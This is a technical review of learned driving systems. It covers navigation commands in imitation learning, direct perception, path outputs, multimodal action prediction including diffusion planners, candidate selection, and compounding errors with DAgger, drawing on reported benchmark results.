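The low completion rate without commands is weak evidence of averaging, because a car with no information about its destination would usually miss it even if it drove perfectly. The infractions are more informative. In the training town, the network without commands drove further between infractions than any other, which doesn't fit the idea that it constantly steered between two branches of a junction. Codevilla and colleagues explain that it was free to take the simpler route at each intersection. A small movement towards one road also changes the next image, which probably helped the network settle on that road. The commands may therefore have helped mostly by telling the car where to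 go, and less by preventing it from steering between left and right.

The arrow helped little, although it was accurate at every moment. It pointed straight at the destination, and the car eventually left the road in that direction. The network has to receive the driver's intention in a form that corresponds to a manoeuvre.

The researchers also trained a one-fifth-scale truck on two hours of remote-controlled driving in a residential area, and tested it on a route with 14 intersections. Averaged over three runs, the branched network missed no turns and needed 0.67 interventions, while the command-input network missed 11.1% of the turns, needed 2.33 interventions and took almost twice as long. They did not test a network without commands on the truck, so this experiment supports branching but doesn't measure how much the commands contributed.

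In *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning* (2019), Hawke, Shen and colleagues at Wayve used the method to drive a full-size car in a European city. They trained the networks on about 30 hours of driving and tested them on two unfamiliar routes of about a kilometre each. With three cameras, the car averaged 306 metres between interventions when it wasn't following another vehicle. It completed 70% of its left turns and 86% of its right turns.

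A version with only a forward camera tended to drive straight past narrow side roads despite a command to turn. Hawke and colleagues attribute this to that part of the scene being outside the camera's view. The versions with side cameras tended not to have this problem, although their overall success rates on turns were about the same. The three commands, left, right and straight, also limited testing to grid-like intersections. At a junction with two exits on the left, "turn left" is still ambiguous.

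### Commands that have too little effect, or too much

Branching makes the network respond to the command, but it also divides the training data. A recorded left turn trains the shared layers and the left-turn branch, but not the right-turn branch. Kishky, Eraqi and Elsayed (2024), in *End-to-end Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-learning*, warn that a car can therefore turn well in one direction and badly in the other. They connected the branches so that each could use features from the others. Together with changes to the loss, this raised the success rate in an unseen simulated environment by 62% on average, relative to Codevilla and colleagues' method.

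A car that always follows commands is dangerous when a command is wrong. Wang, Ścibior and Wood (2019), in *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation*, retested the branched network in CARLA without traffic and found that the published code also contained hand-written adjustments, added after training, to smooth turns and keep the car from stopping. Without these adjustments, the network's success rate fell from 84% to 73% in the training town and from 61% to 54% in the new one.

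Wang and colleagues then changed 10% of the commands at random, so the car might be told to turn left on a straight road. With the hand-written adjustments in place, success in the training town fell from 84% to 19%, and the successful journeys were short. In the training data, turn commands occurred only where a turn was possible, so training had never penalised the turning branches for leaving a straight road.

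To fix this, they copied training examples and gave the copies a wrong command, but kept the action the driver had actually taken. They also gave the network separate variables for the command it received and the command it should carry out. With 10% of commands changed, this version completed 83% of journeys in the training town and 65% in the new one.

Drivers given the same correct command can still act differently. Suppose drivers catch up with a cyclist shortly before a left turn. Half keep their speed and move over to pass, and half slow down and wait behind. All of them have the command "turn left", so a network trained with squared error still averages the two actions.

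Engineers could add the commands "pass" and "wait", but something would then have to choose between them based on the traffic, which a navigation program with only a map can't do. So commands suit decisions that depend on the destination much better than decisions that depend on the traffic.

### Predicting distances and writing down the choice

In direct perception, hand-written rules determine whether the car passes or waits. Chen and colleagues' network always predicts the car's angle to the road. When the car is in a lane, the network also predicts four distances to lane markings and three distances to the cars ahead, one each for the left, current and right lanes. When the car is on a marking, the network predicts the angle, three distances to markings and two to cars ahead. There are 13 indicators in total. Both sets apply for a short stretch as the car moves between the two positions,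 so that the transition is smooth.

The racing game supplied the correct value of every indicator for each training image. If the car ahead is 20 metres away, the right answer is 20 whether the driver is about to pass or to wait, so drivers can disagree without producing conflicting labels. Averaging also does less harm, because if a blurry image is compatible with a distance of 28 or 32 metres, 30 is a reasonable answer.

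The controller runs ten times a second. If the car is approaching another in its lane, the controller checks whether there is a free lane on the left and whether a lane change is allowed. If so, the car moves left. Otherwise the controller checks the right lane in the same way, and if neither lane is suitable, the car slows down. The target speed then depends on the distance s to the car ahead:

$$v=v_{\max}\Bigl(1-e^{-\frac{c}{v_{\max}}s-d}\Bigr)$$

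Here v_max is the highest allowed speed, and c and d are constants that the engineers set. As the gap shrinks, the target speed falls, to a full stop if necessary. To make the car wait instead of pass, an engineer can change a line of the program without retraining the network. An if-statement can also switch abruptly from a left turn to a right turn, so it avoids the problem a continuous steering rule has in front of an obstacle.

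The quality of these decisions depends on the accuracy of the indicators. On unfamiliar tracks in the game, the predicted distance to a car 2 to 50 metres away in the same lane was off by 4.7 metres on average. Chen and colleagues considered car detection reliable up to 30 metres, which was enough at the game's top speed of 72 km/h. They also trained a separate network on real street images. It located nearby cars in such images with an average error of 6.3 metres, about the same as a conventional car detector. They did not drive a real car with the system.

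*Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (Sauer, Savinov and Geiger, 2018) adapted direct perception to driving in towns. Its network predicts six indicators: whether an emergency stop is necessary, whether there is a red light, the speed limit on a sign, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car's angle to the road and its distance from the centre line. The last two depend on a command, because at a junction the line to follow depends on where the car is going. The controller ranks its responses, so an emergency stop overrides a red light, which overrides following the car in front.

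This system completed 64% of journeys through an unseen town with traffic, compared with 38% for conditional imitation learning. In the training town, both completed 83%. The indicators were particularly good for avoiding pedestrians. In the unseen town, the car drove 26.5 km between collisions with them, compared with 1.9 km for conditional imitation learning.

This approach is weak because the controller can't react to anything missing from the list. Sauer and colleagues' controller makes an emergency stop when a car or pedestrian is in a zone that extends 8.2 metres ahead of the front axle and 2 metres to each side. They kept the zone short so that the car would brake hard only when necessary. At 20 km/h, the speed in their comparison, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in just over 2 metres. At 60 km/h it needs about 20 metres, so a pedestrian who triggers the emergency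 stop at the far edge of the zone is already too close for the car to stop in time.

Railings and lamp posts were not on the list, so the controller had no input that could have made it brake for them. In the new town the car hit a static object every 0.36 km, slightly more often than with conditional imitation learning (every 0.40 km). The missing input doesn't explain all of these collisions, since many happened after the car had mounted the pavement on a sharp right turn, and a car sliding along a railing added several to the count.

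Adding an indicator can fix each omission that someone notices. But each new indicator needs labels for the training images and a rule for using it, and a long enough list becomes the full model of the scene that direct perception was meant to avoid. The list also has to include things the designers did not think of, which is hard to do in advance.

### A path instead of a steering angle

By 2020, NVIDIA's network predicted a path for the car instead of a steering command. The path consists of 100 points, one metre apart, in three dimensions relative to the car, and a separate controller steers along it. Bojarski and colleagues give several reasons for the change in their retrospective. The same steering angle can lead to different paths, depending on the car, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. The current steering angle also doesn't show where the car is heading next, and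 it is hard to combine with the output of an obstacle detector.

This answers part of Chen and colleagues' objection that a steering angle is too low-level. At the start of a lane change, the steering may be the same as in a small correction within the lane, but the next 100 metres of the path are clearly different. A path alone does not settle which manoeuvre to make, though, so the engineers gave the network seven outputs:

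- stay in the lane
- change to the left lane, first half
- change to the left lane, second half
- change to the right lane, first half
- change to the right lane, second half
- take the left branch of a split
- take the right branch of a split, such as an exit ramp

An external navigation system chooses among the paths. Splitting each lane change in half helps when the car straddles a lane marking, because the navigation system can track which manoeuvre is under way and select the matching path.

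During training, the network receives the manoeuvre as an extra input, as in Codevilla and colleagues' command-input design. For use in the car, the engineers make one copy of the final layers for each manoeuvre and fix that manoeuvre as the copy's input. The car's computer then processes each image once to get all seven paths. The network still predicts only one path per manoeuvre, unlike networks that propose many candidates for the same situation.

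The engineers also changed the training target. At first they used the human driver's path, but networks trained this way with artificially shifted images drove poorly on real roads. They switched to the lane centre as marked by human labellers, which does not depend on the driver's habits. Drivers typically stray from the centre with a standard deviation of about 20 centimetres.

This convention removes a good deal of ambiguity. If a van is parked in the lane, the lane's centre line still runs through the van, and another system has to detect it and plan a way round. The points are also spaced by distance, not time, so the path doesn't specify whether the car should go now or wait. When the car is behind the cyclist, the network can supply one path for staying in the lane and another for moving left, but the decision to overtake has to come from elsewhere.

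Bojarski and colleagues report that their best version averaged about 500 km of highway driving between takeovers, compared with about 10 km for early versions. They excluded places where highways split or merge and where the instructions are more complex than "follow the road". The 500 km figure is impressive for a single camera without maps, but it mainly reflects the output for staying in the lane and gives almost no information about performance in lane changes and splits, for which the engineers added the other six outputs.

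### What current planners still use

According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), recent end-to-end models are still given the driver's intention, as either a discrete command or a target point (a position on the route relative to the car). *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third form, instructions in ordinary language.

Paths have also stayed in use as network outputs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a general move from imitating low-level control towards structured planning outputs. For example, SafeDriveVLA and TransFuser v6, a planner from *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), both pass a path and a target speed to a controller. Like direct perception, they use a simple controller, but they don't rely on a short list of distances.

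Recent planners also still have the old difficulties with commands. In *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) tested the planner Hydra-MDP on recorded intersections, giving it commands for other directions that were possible there. It failed to follow more than 30% of them. They attribute this partly to training data that pair each scene with only the command the driver followed, because a network can then often predict the recorded path from the scene alone. They built a dataset of 14,918 intersection scenes with every feasible command, and training on it made several kinds of planner more responsive to commands.

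Target points have much the same drawback as the arrow in the 2017 experiment. Nguyen and colleagues found that when the point lay in the next lane, the car steered aggressively towards it, regardless of hazards. They gave the network three points (the previous, current and next ones) instead of one. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, this raised the average score for completing routes without infractions from 87.3 to 89.3 out of 100. The score also rose on a benchmark with longer routes, from 40.7 to 42.1, but results varied so much between training runs on that benchmark that the gain may be due to chance.

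Obeying bad commands is also still a problem. Xie and colleagues took 300 scenes recorded with real sensors and replaced the command with a turn that would cause a collision or take the car off the road. Every planner they tested scored lower. AutoVLA's score fell the most, from 88.2 on the ordinary benchmark to 70.7.

Xie and colleagues also address the ambiguity that remains when the command is correct. The expert driver in their training data is a computer program. Given similar views and the same command to change lanes, it may move at once, wait for a gap or stay put. They therefore labelled every training frame by whether the expert carried out the command immediately, followed it while yielding to hazards, or overrode it. Their network predicts this label before it predicts the movement, so it has to estimate a part of the driver's intention that the command doesn't specify.

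They tested this on 150 simulated routes with instructions that were unsafe in the situation. Predicting the label cut traffic violations from 47 to 10, but collisions only from 46 to 40. It also made the car more hesitant when the instruction was safe. On empty roads, where the car should have followed every instruction, it followed 59.8%, hardly more than the 55.1% without the label. The figure rose to 83.0% when they added a module that predicts how the scene would develop if the car carried out the instruction.

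The predicted label was correct on 90% of new frames. For left turns it was correct on only 77%, because it is hard to tell whether the expert would turn across oncoming traffic at once or yield first.

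## Predicting several possible actions instead of one

Even drivers with the same navigation command differ over whether to pass a cyclist or wait behind, and a network with a single output has to merge their actions into one. A network can instead output a probability for every possible action. For the obstacle in the middle of the road, it would give about half the probability to passing on the left, half to passing on the right, and almost none to driving straight ahead. A further step has to pick the action the car takes.

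### Probabilities for a list of actions

The simplest method divides the range of steering into intervals, or bins, and gives each one a probability. Huazhe Xu, Yang Gao and colleagues at Berkeley used it in 2017 for networks trained on dashcam video. In *End to End Learning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Gao (2019) reports tests on both a choice among discrete actions and continuous lane following.

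Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the bin containing the driver's action. If a share q of the drivers chooses bin k, the average loss is

$$-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$$

and it is lowest when every p equals the corresponding q. Take three bins for the obstacle: left, straight and right. Probabilities of 50%, 0% and 50% match the drivers and give an average loss of 0.69. Moving half of the probability to "straight" doubles the loss to 1.39. Squared error favoured the middle because it lies close to both groups of drivers, whereas cross-entropy takes no account of how close one bin is to another.

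On an ordinary bend, predicting the bin next to the driver's action counts as just as wrong as predicting full lock in the other direction. Narrow bins therefore need a lot of data, and wide bins make the steering coarse.

Separate lists for steering and speed can also produce combinations that no driver chose. Suppose half the drivers brake and stay in the lane, while the other half keep their speed and steer left. Two independent lists give each option 50%, so a quarter of the random draws keep the speed and stay in the lane. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by giving every combination of acceleration and yaw rate (how fast the car's heading changes) its own entry in one list. Their network picks an entry, calculates where the car would be afterwards, and picks the next entry from there, so a plan that starts to the left can continue to the left.

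The entries can also be whole trajectories. According to Zhao and colleagues, the planner VADv2 groups the trajectories in its training data into a fixed set, called a vocabulary, and predicts a probability for each entry. Each way round the obstacle is a separate entry, and so is the path through it, which should get a low probability. However, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *MeanFuser* that a large vocabulary slows the planner down, and that a planner with a small one tends to fail in unfamiliar situations. On the same chip, they measured 20 frames per second for Hydra-MDP, which uses a vocabulary, and 63 for a regression planner.

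VADv2 scored 80.9 points on NAVSIM, below all three regression planners. Hydra-MDP scored 86.5 with a vocabulary of trajectories of the same size, but it also learns how rule-based checks would rate each trajectory. The difference suggests that how a planner chooses from a list of trajectories matters at least as much as having one.

### A mixture of bell curves

Bishop's mixture density network needs no bins. It outputs the parameters of several bell curves and adds them up:

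$$p(a\mid o)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(o)\,\mathcal{N}\bigl(a;\,\mu_k(o),\,\sigma_k^2(o)\bigr)$$

Each curve has a centre μ, a width σ and a weight π, and the weights add up to 1. The network computes these values from the image o. Training minimises −log p(a|o) for the drivers' recorded actions a, which raises the probability density the network assigns to those actions.

For the obstacle, two curves are enough, centred on curvatures of −0.01 and +0.01, each with a weight of one half. If both have a width of 0.001, the density at −0.01 is about 200. The best single bell curve is centred on zero with a width of about 0.01, and its density at −0.01 is only 24. The two curves therefore score much better in training. If 70% of drivers go left, the weights become 0.7 and 0.3 and the centres stay the same.

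The mean of this mixture is still zero in the even case, so a program that steers by the mean would hit the obstacle. It has to use the centre of one curve instead, or an action drawn at random from the mixture. Engineers also have to choose the number of curves, and training can be unstable. When a curve is centred on one recorded action and its width shrinks towards zero, the density there grows without limit, and the loss improves although the network has learned nothing useful.

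### Turning noise into an action

Diffusion doesn't need a list of actions or a fixed number of curves. During training, a program mixes the driver's action a with random noise ε drawn from a bell curve:

$$x_r=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_r}\,a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_r}\,\varepsilon$$

The stage r determines the proportions. At early stages ᾱ is close to 1 and x is almost the original action. At the last stage ᾱ is close to 0 and x is almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy action, the stage and the image, and has to estimate the noise:

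$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon_\theta(x_r,r,o)\rVert^2\bigr]$$

This is a squared error, so the best output is again an average, here the average noise for the particular noisy action. That action is evidence about which group of drivers it came from.

In this example, steering is rescaled so that −1 means passing on the left and +1 means passing on the right. Half the drivers choose each, and the noisy action is 0.4. The table gives the best estimate of the original action at three stages.

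| Weight of the action | Weight of the noise | Best estimate of the original action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

With a lot of noise, a value of 0.4 could have come from either group, so the estimate is close to the average of all drivers. With little noise, the value almost certainly came from a driver who passed on the right, so the estimate is close to the average of only those drivers.

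To produce an action, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in steps. Its first estimates of the action lie near the middle, between left and right. As the noise shrinks, the estimates move to one side, and the random starting value determines which. With a well-trained network and enough steps, about 70% of the samples go left if 70% of the drivers did.

A single denoising step from pure noise returns the average of all drivers' actions, as regression does, because pure noise contains no information about the action. Two steps help only partly. If the car needs to move 1.5 metres sideways to clear the obstacle, even a perfect network would produce many samples that don't move far enough. About two thirds would fall short if action and noise have equal weight at the start of the second step, and about a quarter if ᾱ is 0.9 there. Each extra step takes computing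 time, which is scarce in a moving car.

### The Action Diffusion Transformer

Most recent planners generate a path and leave the steering to a separate controller. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Rodríguez-Vidal, Porres and colleagues, 2026) applies diffusion to the controls instead. Its Action Diffusion Transformer computes steering, throttle and brake for the next moment only, using a front camera, a rear camera, the car's speed and a navigation command. At each moment, it turns ten random starting values into ten candidate actions, removing noise from each in two steps. It carries out the candidate with the smallest average distance to the other nine. The whole process takes 19 milliseconds.

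The researchers started from a regression network called CIL++ and changed one part at a time. They trained on 1,000 recorded clips and tested on the 220 Bench2Drive routes in CARLA.

| Version | Driving score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression (CIL++) | 59.53 | |
| Better decoder, still regression | 67.45 | +7.92 |
| Diffusion, one sample | 70.14 | +2.69 |
| Diffusion, choosing among ten samples | 77.90 | +7.76 |

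The first gain came from the better decoder, which can give more weight to the image features that matter, whereas CIL++ averages them all before it computes an action. This gain is unrelated to multimodality. Replacing regression with diffusion gave the smallest gain of the three. Choosing among the samples gave almost as much as the decoder, but it needs a network that can produce different samples, so that gain is also partly due to diffusion.

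Results on Dev10, a smaller set of routes that the researchers used to develop the design, help show how much each part contributed. Regression with the better decoder scored 74.99 and a single diffusion sample scored 75.23, a gap smaller than the variation of about 2 points between runs. The average of the ten samples scored 78.32, and the chosen sample scored 82.88.

Averaging the samples helped, which is surprising because the average should have been the worst option if the samples usually split into passing on the left and passing on the right. More likely, they usually form one cluster, and a single random sample adds jitter that averaging removes. Part of the gain from choosing a sample is therefore probably steadier steering. The 4.56-point difference between the average and the chosen sample is the best available estimate of how much it helps to keep distinct options separate, but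 it is rough because each version had three runs.

The selection rule doesn't work well with every method of generating random candidates. The researchers also generated candidates from the regression network by randomly switching off some of its units. A single sample scored 59.13, and choosing among ten raised the score to 71.24, still below that of the same network without the added randomness.

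The number of noise-removal steps affected the score roughly as the theory predicts. With one step, the score on Dev10 was 74.97, practically the same as for regression. It rose to 82.88 with two steps and 85.41 with ten, but ten steps took 103 milliseconds.

In the same study, a version without diffusion scored only 44.59 on Dev10. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues take this as evidence that a single predicted action is not sufficient. That is hard to accept, because the other regression network scored 74.99 on the same routes and is the fairer comparison.

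The final system completed 55% of the Bench2Drive routes successfully, compared with 26% for CIL++. On overtaking, the skill closest to the obstacle example, its success rate was 58%, compared with 36%. Its driving score is the highest in the researchers' own comparison, but *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) lists several planners with higher Bench2Drive scores, up to 88.11, although most of them learned from a different expert's driving.

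### When all the samples come out the same

A network that can represent several actions may still produce only one. This happens in mode collapse, when different random starting values lead to nearly the same output. Havrylov, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found in *PRISM* that several trajectories sampled from their planner for the same scene were "nearly identical".

PRISM's network uses the camera images to compute a bell curve over a set of hidden numbers, draws a random sample from it, and turns that sample into a trajectory, without using diffusion. During training, the hidden numbers come from a second bell curve, computed by a network that also receives the recorded future, and a penalty keeps the two curves close together. The hidden numbers could represent the driver's choice, such as left or right, but nothing forces the planner to use them that way. It can learn to produce the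 same trajectory whatever the random sample.

The trajectories were nonetheless about 8% closer to the recorded ones than those of a comparable planner without randomness. A planner can therefore score better on the usual accuracy measure without having learned that several actions are possible, and researchers can detect this only by drawing several samples. Havrylov and colleagues attribute the collapse to the planner they built on, which was designed for single outputs, and to the simplicity of the second network. They limit the finding to the one dataset and one architecture they studied, so it is a reason to check diffusion planners for the same failure but doesn't prove that they have it.

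Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DIVER*, make a more general argument that also covers diffusion. Each recorded scene includes only the trajectory the driver took. The distribution that best fits such data puts all its probability on that trajectory, so a diffusion planner should also collapse to producing it alone. This is correct for a network that memorises every scene separately. But a network that treats similar scenes alike effectively pools their recordings, which can include passes on the left and on the right. Whether a planner collapses then depends on how much the recorded trajectories differ across similar scenes and how finely the network distinguishes between scenes.

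The Action Diffusion Transformer did not collapse completely. The steering values of its ten candidates covered an average range of 0.123, compared with 0.014 for the regression network with randomly disabled units. Values spread over a wide range could still form one broad cluster. But in scenes that Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues plotted, some candidates accelerated and others braked, which is a real split in speed rather than in which side to pass on.

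Other planners are designed to generate varied candidates. MeanFuser groups the training trajectories into clusters and starts from noise centred on each cluster instead of on zero. *ResAD* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) predicts corrections to the path the car would follow at constant velocity, and randomly varies that velocity to get different starting paths. Song and colleagues add reinforcement learning with a reward for greater average distance between candidates. That reward alone would favour swerving onto the pavement, so they combine it with one for keeping clear of obstacles.

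### Separating the path from the speed

A network can avoid some of the disagreement between drivers by predicting path and speed separately. Suppose two drivers reach a junction with crossing traffic, and one goes while the other waits. A planner that predicts the car's position every 0.2 seconds is trained on two different sets of positions, and their average is a car creeping into the junction. But both drivers follow the same path, so if the network predicts the path as points one metre apart and the speed as a separate list, the two examples differ only in speed.

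Holtz and colleagues tested this with and without diffusion, keeping the rest of the planner the same. They counted layout errors (leaving the lane or hitting something fixed) separately from traffic errors (hitting other road users, running red lights or ignoring stop signs).

| Planner | Routes completed successfully | Driving score | Layout errors per route | Traffic errors per route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
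| Single estimate, positions over time | 51.7% | 77.2 | 0.185 | 0.505 |
| Single estimate, path and speed | 57.4% | 82.6 | 0.055 | 0.447 |
| Diffusion, positions over time | 56.2% | 80.7 | 0.147 | 0.391 |
| Diffusion, path and speed | 59.4% | 81.8 | 0.094 | 0.423 |

A single-estimate planner that separates path from speed did as well as diffusion over ordinary trajectories, so a planner can improve a good deal without representing more than one possible action. Separation cut the single-estimate planner's layout errors by more than two thirds, but diffusion did more to reduce traffic errors. This makes sense because the speed in a single-estimate planner is still a compromise between going and waiting.

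Separation does not help with the obstacle in the middle of the road, because the two groups of drivers take different paths. The single estimates in this study also came from a loss that penalises large errors as absolute error does, so they should lean towards the majority more than estimates from a planner trained with squared error would.

With little training data, the single-estimate planner was slightly ahead of the diffusion planner, but it improved more slowly beyond about 8,000 scenes. The diffusion planner kept improving at the same rate up to the largest dataset and ended well ahead. This is plausibly because a small dataset seldom contains enough similar scenes with different outcomes to show that more than one action is possible.

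Both this study and the one on the Action Diffusion Transformer probably understate the value of representing several actions, because they use computer programs as expert drivers. The expert that Holtz and colleagues used follows fixed rules, so it doesn't overtake on some days and wait on others as people do. Disagreement in its data comes mostly from information that the program has but the cameras don't show.

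### Choosing one candidate

These output formats solve the problem that squared error created, because a network can represent passing on the left and passing on the right without giving any weight to the obstacle between them. The system must then choose one action in a separate step, and choosing at random works badly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, checked the trajectories proposed by two diffusion-type planners on NAVSIM's training scenes. In the check for collisions that would be the car's fault, 16.6% of DiffusionDrive's trajectories failed, as did 8.4% of MeanFuser's.

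The rule in the Action Diffusion Transformer needs no knowledge of the scene. With K candidates, and d for the distance between two of them (the average difference in steering, throttle and brake), it computes

$$s_k=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{\ell\neq k}d_{k\ell}$$

for each candidate and takes the lowest. If 70% of the samples pass on the left, a single random sample goes right 30% of the time. Among ten samples, the right-hand group has a majority in only about 5% of draws and ties in another 10%, so the rule mostly follows the majority.

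The result is less reassuring when two groups are equally good. Suppose the candidates differ only in steering, with five turning left and five turning right. The gentlest left turn and the gentlest right turn then tie for the lowest score, and the formula doesn't determine which one to take. Either may be too gentle to clear the obstacle. If drivers are evenly split between left and right, about a quarter of all draws have five candidates on each side.

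Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues write that isolated samples get worse scores, but this isn't true of one that lies between two groups. If four of nine candidates are at −1, four are at +1 and one is at 0, the distances from the one at 0 to the others add up to 8, and those from any other candidate add up to 9. The rule picks the candidate at 0, and the car drives straight into the obstacle. With ten candidates, two at 0 are enough for this to happen.

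The same can happen with speed, because coasting lies between accelerating and braking. In the scenes the researchers plotted, taking the mean or median of the candidates led to coasting, but their rule avoided it, so candidates that fall between two valid actions may be rare in practice. However, using only two steps of noise removal makes them more likely.

A safer method judges each candidate trajectory against the scene. Li and colleagues trained nine small networks to predict the parts of the NAVSIM score, such as whether a trajectory leaves the road or causes a collision. A predicted violation lowers a candidate's total score towards zero, and the car follows the candidate with the highest total. Zheng and colleagues use a similar ranker in ResAD.

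Good planners rarely propose trajectories that only just fail, so the scoring networks are trained on few borderline examples. Li and colleagues made some by shifting the human driver's trajectory in small steps towards the edge of the road or the car in front. The trajectories shifted towards the car ranged from leaving a gap of half a metre to overlapping it by one metre. DiffusionDrive's own choices scored 88.3 on the newer version of the benchmark. Scoring networks raised this to 89.7, and training them with the extra examples raised it to 90.1. Adding the same number of randomly chosen examples instead made no difference.

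Always choosing the best of the same candidates would have scored 95.9, so most of the possible gain has yet to be achieved. With MeanFuser, the chosen trajectory left the drivable area in 1.73% of test scenes, but every candidate did so in only 0.85%. In about half of these failures, the planner had proposed a trajectory that stayed on the road, but the scoring networks selected a different one.

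### Keeping to the choice

A planner also has to choose the same side again a fraction of a second later. The Action Diffusion Transformer draws new random values at each moment and has no memory of its last decision. Suppose a car is 20 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 10 metres per second and making 20 decisions a second. Each time, it is equally likely to steer left or right, at a curvature of 0.01. It makes 40 decisions before it reaches the obstacle, and they mostly cancel out. The car typically ends up about 0.4 metres to one side instead of the 2 metres it needs, which is close to the straight path it would take if the network averaged left and right.

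Wavering between the two sides is less likely in real driving, because a small drift to one side makes the next decision more likely to go the same way. But a planner that chooses by score can also waver if both sides score almost the same.

Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues found that planning further ahead lowered their network's driving score, even though a sequence of actions commits the car to one side. When the network predicted ten actions and the car carried out only the first before planning again, the score on Dev10 fell from 82.88 to 45.19. The score was close to zero when the car carried out several actions from one sequence. They describe this as an open challenge.

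Song and colleagues instead penalise their planner during training for the distance between each new plan and the previous one. This discourages wavering between left and right, but the same penalty applies when the car has to abandon its plan because a child has run into the road. These newer planners therefore do have the difficulty in selecting a command that Chen and colleagues predicted.

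## How small steering errors grow into large ones

A network that always passes obstacles on the same side can still drive off the road. Each steering command moves the car, which changes the next camera image and so the next command. In a recording, the next image depends only on what the human driver did. An open-loop test compares the network's outputs with recorded driving, while a closed-loop test uses them to steer a real or simulated car. A network can do very well in an open-loop test and still fail a closed-loop one.

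### How a car drifts out of its lane

Suppose a motorway is straight, but the network outputs a curvature of 0.0001 per metre instead of zero. That is a turn with a radius of 10 kilometres, too gentle for most passengers to notice. If nothing corrects it, the car is half a metre off course after 100 metres and 2 metres off after 200, because the sideways movement grows with the square of the distance. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane crosses the marking after about 130 metres, which takes just over four seconds at 108 km/h.

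The squared error of each command is only 0.00000001, a ten-thousandth of the lowest error any output could reach in the example of the evenly split drivers. The average error also doesn't show whether the individual errors add up. If the network gives one command per metre and each is wrong by 0.0001, randomly to the left or right, the mean squared error is the same as before, but the car is typically only 16 centimetres off course after 200 metres.

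How far the car drifts depends mostly on whether the network steers back towards the centre. Suppose it has the same constant error, but adds a correction of 0.001 for every metre the car is off centre and straightens the car as it returns. The car then settles 10 centimetres from the centre, where the correction cancels the error.

A network can learn to steer back to the centre of the lane only from views of the road from off-centre positions, and recordings of good driving contain few of them. Human drivers' position in the lane has a standard deviation of about 20 centimetres, so a view from a metre off-centre is five standard deviations from the usual one. The network's steering there is partly guesswork. If it is wrong, the car moves further out, where the network has had even less training. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a network was trained on and those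 it meets in use. Here the network's own steering causes it, though unfamiliar scenes can too.

### How fast mistakes can accumulate

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Take a drive of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean being off the road. Let ε be the network's error rate on the views the expert meets, that is, how often it picks a different action from the expert. The expected total cost J of the network π is then at most

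$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

where π* is the expert. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the network can add a cost of up to 10.

A network that is right 99.9% of the time can still average a penalty of 10 per drive, because ε is an average over all steps and the mistakes can all come at the start. In that worst case, the network makes a mistake on the first step of one drive in ten, and if the car never recovers, each of those drives has a penalty of 100. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the drive, the average is about 5.

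The bound describes only the worst case. At this error rate, it exceeds the highest possible cost once a drive is longer than 1,000 steps, or 33 seconds at 30 commands per second. It also treats each action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice between left and right better than a predicted curvature, which is always slightly off.

A better bound is possible if the error rate is low on the views that the network's own driving produces. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved that in this case

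$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, errors at the same rate of 0.001 over the same 100 steps add at most 0.1. For a small drift, u is small because the expert quickly steers back. If one wrong action can put the car in a ditch, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the quadratic one.

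To get a low error rate on those views, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a network on the expert's driving.
2. Let the network drive, and record what it sees.
3. Have the expert label each recorded view with the right action.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new network, and repeat from step 2.

The proof for DAgger shows that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the networks has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest error rate any single network could reach on the views from all the rounds. The proof assumes unlimited examples in each round and a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover steering networks. The comparison of 10 with 0.1 also overstates DAgger's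 advantage, because it leaves out the constant and assumes the same error rate on views that are harder to get right.

DAgger worked well in a kart-racing game on a track floating in space. A simple linear controller steered the kart five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. With ordinary behaviour cloning, training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training and never fell off after 15.

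In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck right in front of one, a position the expert was never in.

### Teaching the network to recover

DAgger is awkward to use with real cars. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists three drawbacks: labelling is tedious for people, the robot may enter dangerous situations while it is still learning, and repeated retraining takes a lot of computing. In a car, the expert would also have to say how they would steer while a half-trained network steered.

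Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA used artificially shifted and rotated images for their 2016 network. The shifts and rotations were random, with a standard deviation twice that of human drivers, so about one shift in eighty would be larger than a metre. For each image, the engineers chose a steering command that would bring the car back to the right position and direction within two seconds.

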